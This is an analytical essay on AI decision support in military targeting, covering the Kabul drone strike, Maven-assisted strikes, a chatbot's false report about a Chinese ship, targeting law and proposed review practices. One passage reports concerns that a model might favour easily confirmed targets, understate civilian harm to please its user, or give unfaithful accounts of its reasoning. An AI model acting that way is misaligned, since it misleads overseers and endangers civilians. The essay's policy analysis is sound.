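In the 36 hours before the strike, US leaders at the airport and in the strike cell (the team in Qatar that ran the operation) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some of it conflicted, and white Corollas came up repeatedly. McKenzie described sending as many as six drones to watch a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021, briefing transcript). Ahmadi's car stopped there at 8.52 a.m., and the drones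 followed it for the rest of the day. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes how analysts interpreted what followed, drawing on 66 pages of an internal inquiry that The New York Times obtained by suing.

| What the drones showed | How the analysts read it | What the Times and others later found |
|---|---|---|
| A man at the compound hands over a bag | A handover like one before the airport bombing, in which the attacker used a computer bag | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
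| Men get in and out, some with bags or boxes | Movements connected with an attack | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men load the boot with care | Explosives, judging by the "careful handling and size" | He was taking water home to his family |
| The car takes an "erratic route" | Avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K told its members to do | He was running errands for work |
| Someone shuts a gate behind the car and a man approaches it | A staging post and an accomplice | He had reached home, and the man was his cousin |

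McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike". In the same briefing, he said that his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life, meaning a person's normal daily routine. Both statements are fair, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but not long enough to learn whether its driver carries water home every evening.

The details in the table added little real evidence, because most of them were as likely to come from an aid worker as from a bomber. Suppose that, after the first stop, there was a one in ten chance that the car carried a bomb. If five later observations were independent, and each was twice as likely to come from a bomber as from an innocent driver, the probability would rise to 78 per cent. If each was only 1.1 times as likely, the probability would rise to 15 per cent. The analysts seem to have treated weak evidence of this second kind as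 if it were the stronger kind. More hours of video would have given them more weak evidence to misread.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the mistaken strike to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and finds no violation of the law of war. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in ways that support existing beliefs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, Said told reporters that the intelligence itself had probably been sound and that the mistake was connecting it to that house and that car. The next day's rocket attack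 on the airport did come from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the suspected compound.

Nobody in the strike cell had the job of arguing that Ahmadi's behaviour was innocent. Said recommended adding someone to do this, known as a red team. According to AP's *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), this person would point out that activity which seemed to confirm the threat "could also be very benign". The teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, which made a challenge from outside the cell less likely to be noticed. A defence official told AP that better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

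A red team would have needed facts to argue from. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the cell didn't know one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid organisation. It adds that the Corolla is Afghanistan's most common car. Either fact would have given a sceptic a better case than a general reminder to keep an open mind. Software could have supplied the office's address if anyone had entered it in a database that the cell consulted.

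An image detector that found the farmer in under a second might also have found the children, which would have given the strike cell a reason to hold fire even if it still believed that the car carried a bomb. Said found that a child was visible in the courtyard two minutes before launch but easy to miss. Frames from nine seconds before launch showed two children and four adults. The CIA had also observed children by drone, but its warning did not reach the strike cell in time. However, the detector could also have marked every bag and box that day and given the analysts more to misinterpret.

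The bias continued after the missile hit. Within 20 minutes, several officials knew that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties, and within three hours analysts had assessed that three children were dead. Central Command still said publicly that it had "no indications" of civilian deaths. Observers took a large fireball as confirmation that the car had held explosives, though military officials later concluded that a propane tank had probably caught fire. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous" three days after it took place. The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published its own investigation.

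Reporters could reach Ahmadi's street and interview his family and colleagues. Just Security notes that strikes in remote places, including Lower Shabelle in Somalia, have not received such detailed coverage. The Kabul strike is therefore good evidence of how people make such a mistake but weak evidence of how often they do. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) reviews the causes of civilian harm in thousands of incidents over some fifteen years. In one incident, a pilot connected a threat report with the wrong location, and the attack killed or injured civilians and friendly troops. Human-only targeting also harms civilians, so software could improve on it as well as do worse.

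### What a fair comparison would need

The US military does not appear to keep even a basic record of which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets. The Pentagon later accepted that one of the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked about his death, Central Command first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those the technology officer had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

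A useful strike record would include what the software detected or recommended, its confidence score, whether a person had already seen the object, and what the reviewer changed. A simple yes or no on whether software was used would be a start, but it would not distinguish a van that only the software had noticed from a barracks that analysts had watched for months and also viewed on a Maven screen. The NGA already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products, and staff could copy it into the strike file.

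A comparison group of strikes targeted by humans alone is hard to find. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The few strikes without it probably differed in other ways, such as urgency or secrecy, so comparing the two groups would be misleading.

Older records may allow a better comparison, because Maven did not reach every base at once. By 2018 it was at more than 60 sites. Researchers with access to the files could compare bases that received the software early with similar bases that did not yet have it, under the same rules of engagement. If, for example, the share of strikes harming civilians had risen from 14 to 20 per cent at bases with Maven and from 14 to 24 per cent at those without it, the software would seem to have prevented four harmful strikes in every hundred, even though harm rose in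 both groups. The Somali figures cannot rule out such a result, because they cover only one country and include no group without the software.

For new strikes, an army could give the same sensor feeds to two teams, one with the software and one without, and have each prepare its own file on the target. If the teams disagreed about who or what was there, the commander would hold the attack until somebody found out why. This would work for targets that planners know about days ahead, but a van approaching a raid leaves no time for two teams.

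Independent investigators would then have to establish whom each strike had hit. They should not know which strikes had used software, and they should examine both groups equally thoroughly, including strikes nobody has complained about. Outside counts can eventually change official ones. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report that acknowledged those deaths in Yemen after Airwars had documented the bombing campaign strike by strike.

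The study would also have to be large. By the standard formula, it would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20 to 15 per cent. Shabibi had 217 strikes in total. The war in Iran produced enough strikes, but almost all of them involved Maven.

Harm per strike would be too narrow a measure on its own. If software halved the risk in each strike but tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. A commander might still defend the extra strikes because they destroyed launchers that were killing soldiers. That defence would be closer to Maven's original purpose, since its creators mainly wanted to prevent deaths among soldiers and gave little attention to civilian casualties, according to Inside Story's review of Manson's book. The comparison should therefore count enemy targets correctly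 hit and missed as well as civilians harmed. It would also need to include the nominations that staff rejected, because a strike called off when someone notices a farmer leaves no physical evidence for investigators.

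## The false chatbot report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September 2026, describes a rare public case of an operation called off in time. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Officials then examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The report's central claim seems never to have been true.

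### What CNN's sources said

The sources are anonymous, and they do not all vouch for the same parts of the story. The attributions below come from the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and from TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*.

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | Four people familiar with the episode |
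| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another person familiar with the incident |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One person |
| A government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one, with government intelligence added | One official familiar with the military's use of AI |
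| The military has met other AI hallucinations | US officials |

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its declared cargo. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence to produce its conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put that conclusion into the military's usual report format.

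Accounts of CNN's story differ on the role of Special Operations Command Pacific and on who found the error. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at the command, while TechSpot writes that the intelligence about the manifest originated there. Both may be right. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with finding the error, but CNN credits officials who "dug deeper" into the analyst's report.

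CNN could not learn what the ship was actually carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was headed. Nobody has identified the chatbot or published the analyst's question, its answer or the finished report. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter refers to a "potential" hallucination, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish that the failure occurred. Four sources make the outline credible, but the details could change if an inspector general publishes the file.

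The remark about a war is one person's opinion. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a partisan blog post, recalls a Wall Street Journal report of December 2025 that US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the month before. They removed Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile programme, then let the ship continue. That seizure did not lead to a war, but boarding a Chinese vessel over a false nuclear claim would have been more provocative, so the danger was real, though nobody can say how large. The earlier seizure may also have made the false report easier to believe.

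### How a manifest could become a nuclear cargo

A manifest does not usually show what a buyer will do with the goods, and many parts used in nuclear programmes also have ordinary uses. Suppose, for example, that this one listed forty crates of frequency converters, which control the speed of electric motors. Textile mills and plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges both use them.

A language model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece by how probable it is given the text so far. It has learned in training what frequency converters are for. If no document names the buyer, the model can answer that the buyer is unknown, but it can also supply one that fits the surrounding text, and a nuclear programme fits well after a prompt about a Chinese ship and a war with Iran. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*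 notes that recent models make things up less often than older ones but still make mistakes.

The chatbot can also make errors when it combines sources. In the example, an intercepted call might mention "the delivery for the institute", and a website might describe an institute in the same city that once did centrifuge research. The chatbot could then write that the converters are going to the centrifuge institute. Each document contains what the chatbot took from it, but neither connects the ship with that institute. Data-fusion software can make the same mistake when it assigns a radio signal to the wrong truck, but the mistake is harder to see in a paragraph of good English.

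The chatbot's answer also omits the sources' grades unless developers build the software to include them. An analyst might have graded the intercept B2, which is fairly good, and the website F6, which means unknown, but the answer would combine both in one sentence with the same confidence. The model may add "likely", but that word can come from the usual style of intelligence reports rather than from any weighing of the evidence.

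News coverage called the error a hallucination, the usual term for content that a model invents. The published facts also fit other explanations. The chatbot may have confused two technical terms, or it may have correctly said that the goods could serve a nuclear programme and somebody later dropped the "could". The analyst may also have asked a leading question, such as which items on the list would be useful for a bomb. A better model might not confuse the terms, but avoiding leading questions would require better training for the analyst. Brittiney V asserts that words such as "Iran" and "nuclear" pushed the chatbot towards the most dramatic story. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't be confirmed without the chat log.

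### What the format added and removed

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Most officers would recognize a chatbot's answer on a screen and want to know where it came from, but once the claim was in the standard format, it looked like any other report. Readers of such reports usually assume that a trained person has reviewed the underlying material, and commanders treated this one as accurate.

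Reformatting can also strengthen a claim without anybody intending to. In the invented case, the first answer might read, "The listed items are consistent with equipment used in uranium enrichment." A request for a one-line summary could turn this into "Vessel carrying enrichment equipment", and a subject line into "Nuclear components aboard". Each version resembles the one before, but the last is an accusation, whereas the first would also be true of a shipment to a textile mill. If the analyst pasted in only the chatbot's answer, the software drafting the report had no manifest to compare it with and could not catch the error.

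A human typist can drop a qualification in the same way. But analysts who hand over the drafting lose a chance to catch the error. When they write a report themselves, they have to put the link between manifest and weapon into their own words, and may then notice that they have no source for it.

### What the analytic standards ask for

US intelligence agencies have written standards for this problem, partly because people made a similar mistake before chatbots existed. In 2002, most of the agencies judged that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. After that failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required common analytic standards. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203, dates from 2015, and a companion, Directive 206, covers how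 to cite sources.

| Step in the ship case | What the directives require | A question that could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks a chatbot about the manifest | A description of the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Which document says that the cargo is nuclear? |
| The chatbot combines intercepts with open sources | A clear line between information and the analyst's assumptions and judgements | Does any single source connect this ship with a weapons programme? |
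| The chatbot settles on one conclusion | Analysis of alternatives | Who else buys these goods? |
| AI drafts the report | An expression of uncertainty and an explanation of its causes | How likely is this, and what would change the assessment? |
| The report circulates | Citations that let readers trace each source | Who has read the manifest? |

Nobody needs to understand language models to ask these questions. The last is probably the easiest to answer, since one telephone call could have settled it before any aircraft took off.

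Stating uncertainty would have helped most if the analyst had broken the claim into parts. In the invented example, suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the crates contain what the manifest lists. If they do, there is a 50 per cent chance that they are going to the institute, and if they are, a 30 per cent chance that the institute works on weapons. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14 per cent. Directive 203 gives set phrases for ranges of probability, and 14 per cent falls under "very unlikely". A commander who read that phrase and a note that a chatbot had proposed the link to the institute would have had good reason to ask for more intelligence rather than send a boarding party.

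The directives may not have applied in full, because they govern analytic products. A report that only passes on what a source provided follows different rules, and it is unclear which kind this was. If the analyst presented it as source reporting, that was a serious error, because a chatbot that summarises an intercept and a website has not observed anything. The report should carry the grades of the intercept and the website, with no separate source grade for the chatbot's output.

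A language model can also produce text that meets the directives in form. If an analyst asks for alternatives, a confidence level and a paragraph on sources, a current model will supply all three in seconds, often well. Asking for these early could improve the work. For example, a request for five innocent uses of the cargo might have stopped the report. But a model can also invent an assessment of reliability, or cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, so somebody has to check a few of the citations before a reader can rely on them.

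### Was it only misuse?

One defence of the chatbot is that the analyst misused it. The Maritime Executive notes that companies adopting AI stress that the person who delivers a piece of work remains accountable for it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, is similarly strict about commands. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes him as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The defence is right about accountability, because the analyst put the claim into an official report and others acted on it.

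Misuse is a less satisfactory explanation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aimed to give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel at every level of classification. TechSpot reports growing pressure on analysts to issue reports faster with AI, and Schuler notes that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI generates. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reports that Marines on an earlier Pacific deployment had tested generative AI for similar work, sorting foreign intelligence and alerting their superiors to threats. When so many people have these tools and are under pressure to work quickly, some of them will trust AI too much, and punishing one analyst will do little to stop the others.

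The other defence is that the check worked, since nobody boarded the ship. This deserves weight, because a military that stops an operation minutes or hours before it starts is better than one that goes ahead because the aircraft are already in the air. How reassuring this is depends on why officials looked again. If somebody has to reread the underlying intelligence before every boarding, the procedure worked, though late. If one officer happened to find the claim odd, the outcome was partly luck. It is unclear from CNN's published account which of these happened.

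One success also doesn't show how many false reports get through. A report that raises the prospect of a clash with China gets attention from senior officials that most reports never receive. Suppose that 100 false reports circulate, and five propose something so grave that officials re-examine the evidence. If that catches 90 per cent of the five, and ordinary reading catches 20 per cent of the other 95, about 76 false reports survive. The public would be most likely to hear of the few that officials stopped at the last minute. An error rate for chatbots can't be calculated from this case either, because nobody has counted the accurate reports that analysts have written with them, or the false ones they have written without them.

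### From a ship to a truck

Sourcing would be lost in the same way on land. In the earlier farm example, an analyst might ask a chatbot what two people are doing as they carry long boxes to a military truck near a suspected rocket battalion. "Possibly loading rockets" is a fair answer, but after one round of summarising it could enter the nomination as "rockets being loaded". Analysts would still need to know whether anybody had seen a rocket or, in the ship's case, the cargo.

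Far more is recorded about a ship than about a farm truck, including its name, owner, port of departure and cargo, so officials can check a claim they doubt. They also have more time, because a ship takes days to cross an ocean, while a launcher may leave within minutes. But a drone can often watch a truck directly, and its video may contradict an invented detail, though it helps little if that detail is about what is inside a box or whom the driver works for.

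The planned actions also differ. The boarding party would have tested the claim by opening the crates, at some risk of a fight with the crew and a crisis with Beijing. An artillery strike would destroy the boxes unopened and kill the people carrying them. A strike on one truck is also unlikely to prompt a senior official to review the original evidence, so the last person to read the report before the gun fires may have to be the first to read it carefully. That person could not learn from the US Army's shortest target report where the word "rockets" came from.

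## Rules and working practices meant to protect human judgement

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or approve a strike to do everything feasible to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. This duty still applies when software has prepared the target file. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the protocol. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons adds little to this duty because it does not cover the software that prepares target files.

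### What the duty to verify requires

What is feasible depends on the surroundings and on the time and resources available. A commander under rocket fire with one drone overhead can do less than one who plans to bomb a building next week. Just Security argues that the duty requires at least reasonably current data, and that records years out of date are hard to defend when the target is a fixed site that is easy to observe. If there is doubt about whether a school or house has a military use, the attacker must presume that it does not. Attackers must also take constant care throughout an operation, so if a child walked out of the farmhouse after the commander had approved the strike, the commander would have to reconsider it.

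Software changes which checks are feasible. If a program needs only seconds to compare this month's image of a building with one from ten years ago, an army that owns it can hardly argue that nobody had time to look. Automation may therefore raise the legal standard as well as help armies to meet it. But an officer with 400 files to approve has little time for each, and the headquarters created that shortage of time when it bought software to produce more files. An army shouldn't be able to use the shortage as an excuse, although the word "feasible" doesn't clearly rule that out.

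The ICRC holds that people must make the legal determinations themselves, and considers that an officer who relies solely on the output of one decision-support system is unlikely to have met the duty to assess the available information. This standard is hard to apply because a fused output can draw on dozens of feeds and still depend on one old database entry for the fact that matters. A reviewer would have to count the independent observations of that fact. At the farm, there were no independent observations of a rocket.

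### The reasonable commander

After a mistaken strike, lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. They often trace this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because he had honestly believed the danger was real. Just Security summarises the current US position as holding that a reasonable view held in good faith satisfies the obligation. A sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful, though it may reduce the officer's guilt.

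When a machine made the assessment, whether the commander acted reasonably depends partly on what the commander knew about the machine. If testers had warned that the classifier's scores are far too high in snow, relying on a score of 0.9 in snowy weather would be hard to call reasonable. If nobody had tested the software in snow, relying on that score would seem more excusable, but the people in the truck would be in just as much danger. The standard therefore gives an army little reason to find out how its tools fail, unless investigators also ask why nobody tested them.

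Punishing an individual is harder still. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent for a war crime, and an honest mistake involves no such intent. According to Just Security, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law is more realistic, because negligence is enough. The prosecutor would still have to tie the failure to a particular person who knew, or should have known, that the check was their job. Just Security also says the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, which would leave out a civilian who maintained the database or an engineer who trained the model. Under US doctrine, targeting officers, lawyers and the commander share the work of verification, so each may assume another has done it. A lawyer who reviews a file built on an outdated record will probably find nothing wrong.

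### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank them. The Maven Smart System does much the same, but the directive covers these functions only when they are part of a weapon system.

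Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain the logic of the exclusion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it. The policy therefore relies on that person to catch the error. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call this presumption flawed because the software shapes the choice before the person sees it. In the earlier calculations, for example, the reviewers who consulted the same faulty database as the software approved the software's errors without being careless.

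Under the directive, a recognition model in a drone that selects and attacks targets by itself would normally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The same model would need no such approval in Maven, even if it contributed to a thousand strikes. The law of war and the ordinary targeting manuals would still apply to those strikes.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the year's policy changes sped up AI adoption. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a January strategy that set up a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. The strategy also requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. On 1 May, the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of such models on its most secret networks to eight. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made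 assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were worth removing, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They argue that haste may slow adoption, because operators who discover a model's faults for themselves will stop using it. This is plausible, given that the special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected an early version of Maven.

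Congress considered tighter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing without real human control. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the bill.

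The most detailed text is a separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Senate on 8 June. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. Systems would have to keep records of the data behind each selection and of what their operators did, and give operators near-real-time information about the quality of the data.

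The bill covers AI that recommends or ranks targets, but like the directive, it applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A supplier could argue that a platform which sends its recommendations to the artillery's own computers is not a weapon system. The bill also designates the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system. That officer can change how a headquarters works, but is unlikely to have read the file on a particular truck. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, on which there is still no agreement. An update that settled whether Maven counts as one of these weapon systems would do more for target files than another promise of human control.

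### Where the proposals differ

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use Israel's reported systems to argue that such tools are less harmless than the word "support" implies. Because the tools help to identify, select and nominate targets, they can limit people's role in decisions with legal consequences, or even exclude them. Dorsey and Bo want regulators, armies and engineers to look beyond autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun agree that decision support raises separate problems, but leave open whether it needs separate international talks. States could add it to existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a new process, or take no specific approach, and SIPRI finds that the evidence could justify any of these.

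The ICRC concentrates on how an army designs and uses a tool, while IAPS gives the Pentagon a list of things to do.

| Proposal | What would change | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsey and Bo | Regulators would examine the whole targeting cycle, not only the weapon | Which particular uses to restrict |
| SIPRI | States would choose a forum and commission research on the gaps in knowledge | Which of the three routes to take |
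| ICRC | Users could challenge an output, check it against another source and take time to deliberate | How much time is enough |
| IAPS | Directive 3000.09 would cover decision support, with a named person accountable for each engagement and a review of each AI-generated target at every stage | How to staff the reviews |

The IAPS plan is the easiest to audit, since an inspector could check whether a named person had reviewed each file. It is also the easiest to satisfy without a real review, because someone could enter a name and click through each stage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to buy systems that give faithful, readable accounts of their reasoning. That would help a reviewer, but models can produce false reasons for their answers, so a readable account may not be faithful. The ICRC's test is closer to what matters, which is whether the reviewer could have found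 the mistake, but it would be harder for an inspector to measure.

The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testing cannot anticipate. IAPS adds that a model might learn to favour easily confirmed but unimportant targets, or understate civilian harm to match what its user wants to hear. Researchers have seen such faults in experiments with leading models, but no case in a targeting headquarters is publicly known. Requiring a person to sign off on a model's output gives little protection if the model has learned what that person tends to approve.

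### Is human approval enough?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot write laws, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) on 16 September 2026. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that they told members human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. None of them represented a military command or a software supplier. Their testimony is informed opinion, and it matches the Israeli officer's account of approving names in 20 seconds better than it matches the experiments, in which soldiers often distrusted the machine.

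Commanders usually answer that a person makes the final decision. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain (the process of finding and striking targets) and AI controlling it. In his view, the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. That is a better standard than requiring only a signature, but applying it requires some way to tell when people have stopped exercising judgement. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours, or one every 173 seconds. Many people working in parallel could have judged each target properly at that pace. The time they spent on each file and how often they rejected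 a target would show whether they did, and the Pentagon could publish both figures without naming a target.

### Six working practices

An army can change how its headquarters works without a new law. There is little evidence for the most commonly suggested changes, and most of it comes from outside targeting.

| Practice | What would have to change | Main cost | Tested or only recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
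| Independent re-checking of sources | A second analyst judges the original reports before seeing the software's answer | Up to twice the analysis time | Committing to an answer first helped in laboratory studies, mostly of civilians |
| Visible age and origin of data | Each claim carries its source and the date somebody last observed it | Analysts' hours to refresh records | Recommended |
| A staff member who challenges | One person has the job, the raw reports and the power to pause a strike | A trained officer on every shift | Recommended after the Kabul strike |
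| Limits on targets per reviewer | Targets above the limit wait | More reviewers or fewer strikes | The ICRC recommends time to deliberate, without a number |
| Training on failure | Staff practise on cases the tool gets wrong | Training days, repeated when the model changes | Indirect evidence from experiments on cadets |
| Keeping analysts practised | Staff regularly work without the software | Lower output on those days | A precaution against a predicted loss of skill |

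If each of a thousand targets a day had four ten-minute reviews, as the IAPS plan might require, the reviews would take about 667 hours, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts. That is about four times the size of the 20-person cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but the two groups together would be only about a twentieth the size of the 2,000-person cell that the 20-person cell matched. An army could therefore assign a small part of the staff it saves to re-checking. Reviewers could also save time by first checking the one claim that would stop the strike if it were false, such as who owns a truck.

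Displaying a date on each record is easy, but keeping the records current takes a lot of staff time. The US Army already treats a sighting of a vehicle as stale once the vehicle's dwell time has passed, and a database could give building records a similar expiry date. If a command holds 10,000 building records and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all once a year would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time analysts. Automation is well suited to a first pass that picks out buildings whose appearance has changed. The system has to display the date of the last observation. If it shows the date of the last edit instead, an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake will make a ten-year-old record look new. Up-to-date building records would help with a barracks that has become a clinic, but they would not show who owns the truck under the trees.

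A designated challenger needs standing as much as scepticism. Staff will soon ignore a challenger who objects to every target, and a challenger who depends on the targeting chief for promotion may not object at all. The challenger therefore needs a separate superior and an hour with the raw reports. Mandel and Tetlock complain that intelligence agencies adopt remedies without good evidence, and their criticism applies to the use of challengers too. A simple trial would plant errors in exercise files and compare how many the staff caught with and without a challenger.

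Limits on each reviewer's workload are useful only if targets above the limit wait. If each reviewer could assess at most 40 targets a shift, 1,000 targets a day would require 25 reviewer shifts, and 5,000 would require 125. The headquarters would then have to decide which targets deserve attention, a choice otherwise left to chance when tired reviewers skim. Staff would be tempted to label every target urgent to avoid the queue, so someone would have to count the exemptions.

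Training works best when it covers the specific mistakes a model makes. General warnings that labels could be wrong seem to have led the Australian cadets to ignore correct labels as well as false ones. An officer who has seen the classifier mistake ten snow-covered tractors for tanks knows which of its labels to doubt, but this knowledge goes out of date when the model changes. Schiff's bill would have training reviewed every quarter, so a new model that arrived just after a review could be in use for nearly three months before the next one. Retraining staff before each new model goes live would be safer, but it would probably break the 30-day deadline.

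Airport screening software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A headquarters could combine training with testing in the same way by planting false target nominations among the real ones in an exercise. This would be risky in wartime because a planted target might reach the guns, so the system would need a block that no officer could override.

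### Keeping analysts able to disagree

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments independently. That would weaken every safeguard that relies on a person, since a reviewer who can no longer interpret an intercept cannot tell when an AI summary of it is wrong. It would also leave a brigade less able to assess intelligence when jamming cuts its link to the software. This loss is a forecast, and an army would have to test its analysts before and after introducing the software to measure it.

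Regular practice without software need not reduce output much. If an analyst handles 50 nominations a day with software and five without it, one manual day in ten lowers the average from 50 to 45.5, a fall of 9 per cent. The manual days would also produce the human-only results that researchers need for a fair comparison with the machine. An army need not preserve every old skill. If software finds trucks in images better than people do, there is no benefit in having analysts draw boxes around them. It is worth preserving the skills reviewers use to catch mistakes, such as grading a source, noticing a missing report and knowing how people in a district live.

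### When waiting costs soldiers' lives

The strongest objection to all of these practices is that they take time, and the enemy will not wait. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for policy attention to autonomous targeting, concedes that the case for military AI is serious because it handles information faster than any human team can. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. His example supports having fast defences more strongly than it supports rushing the intelligence on a possible target such as a farm.

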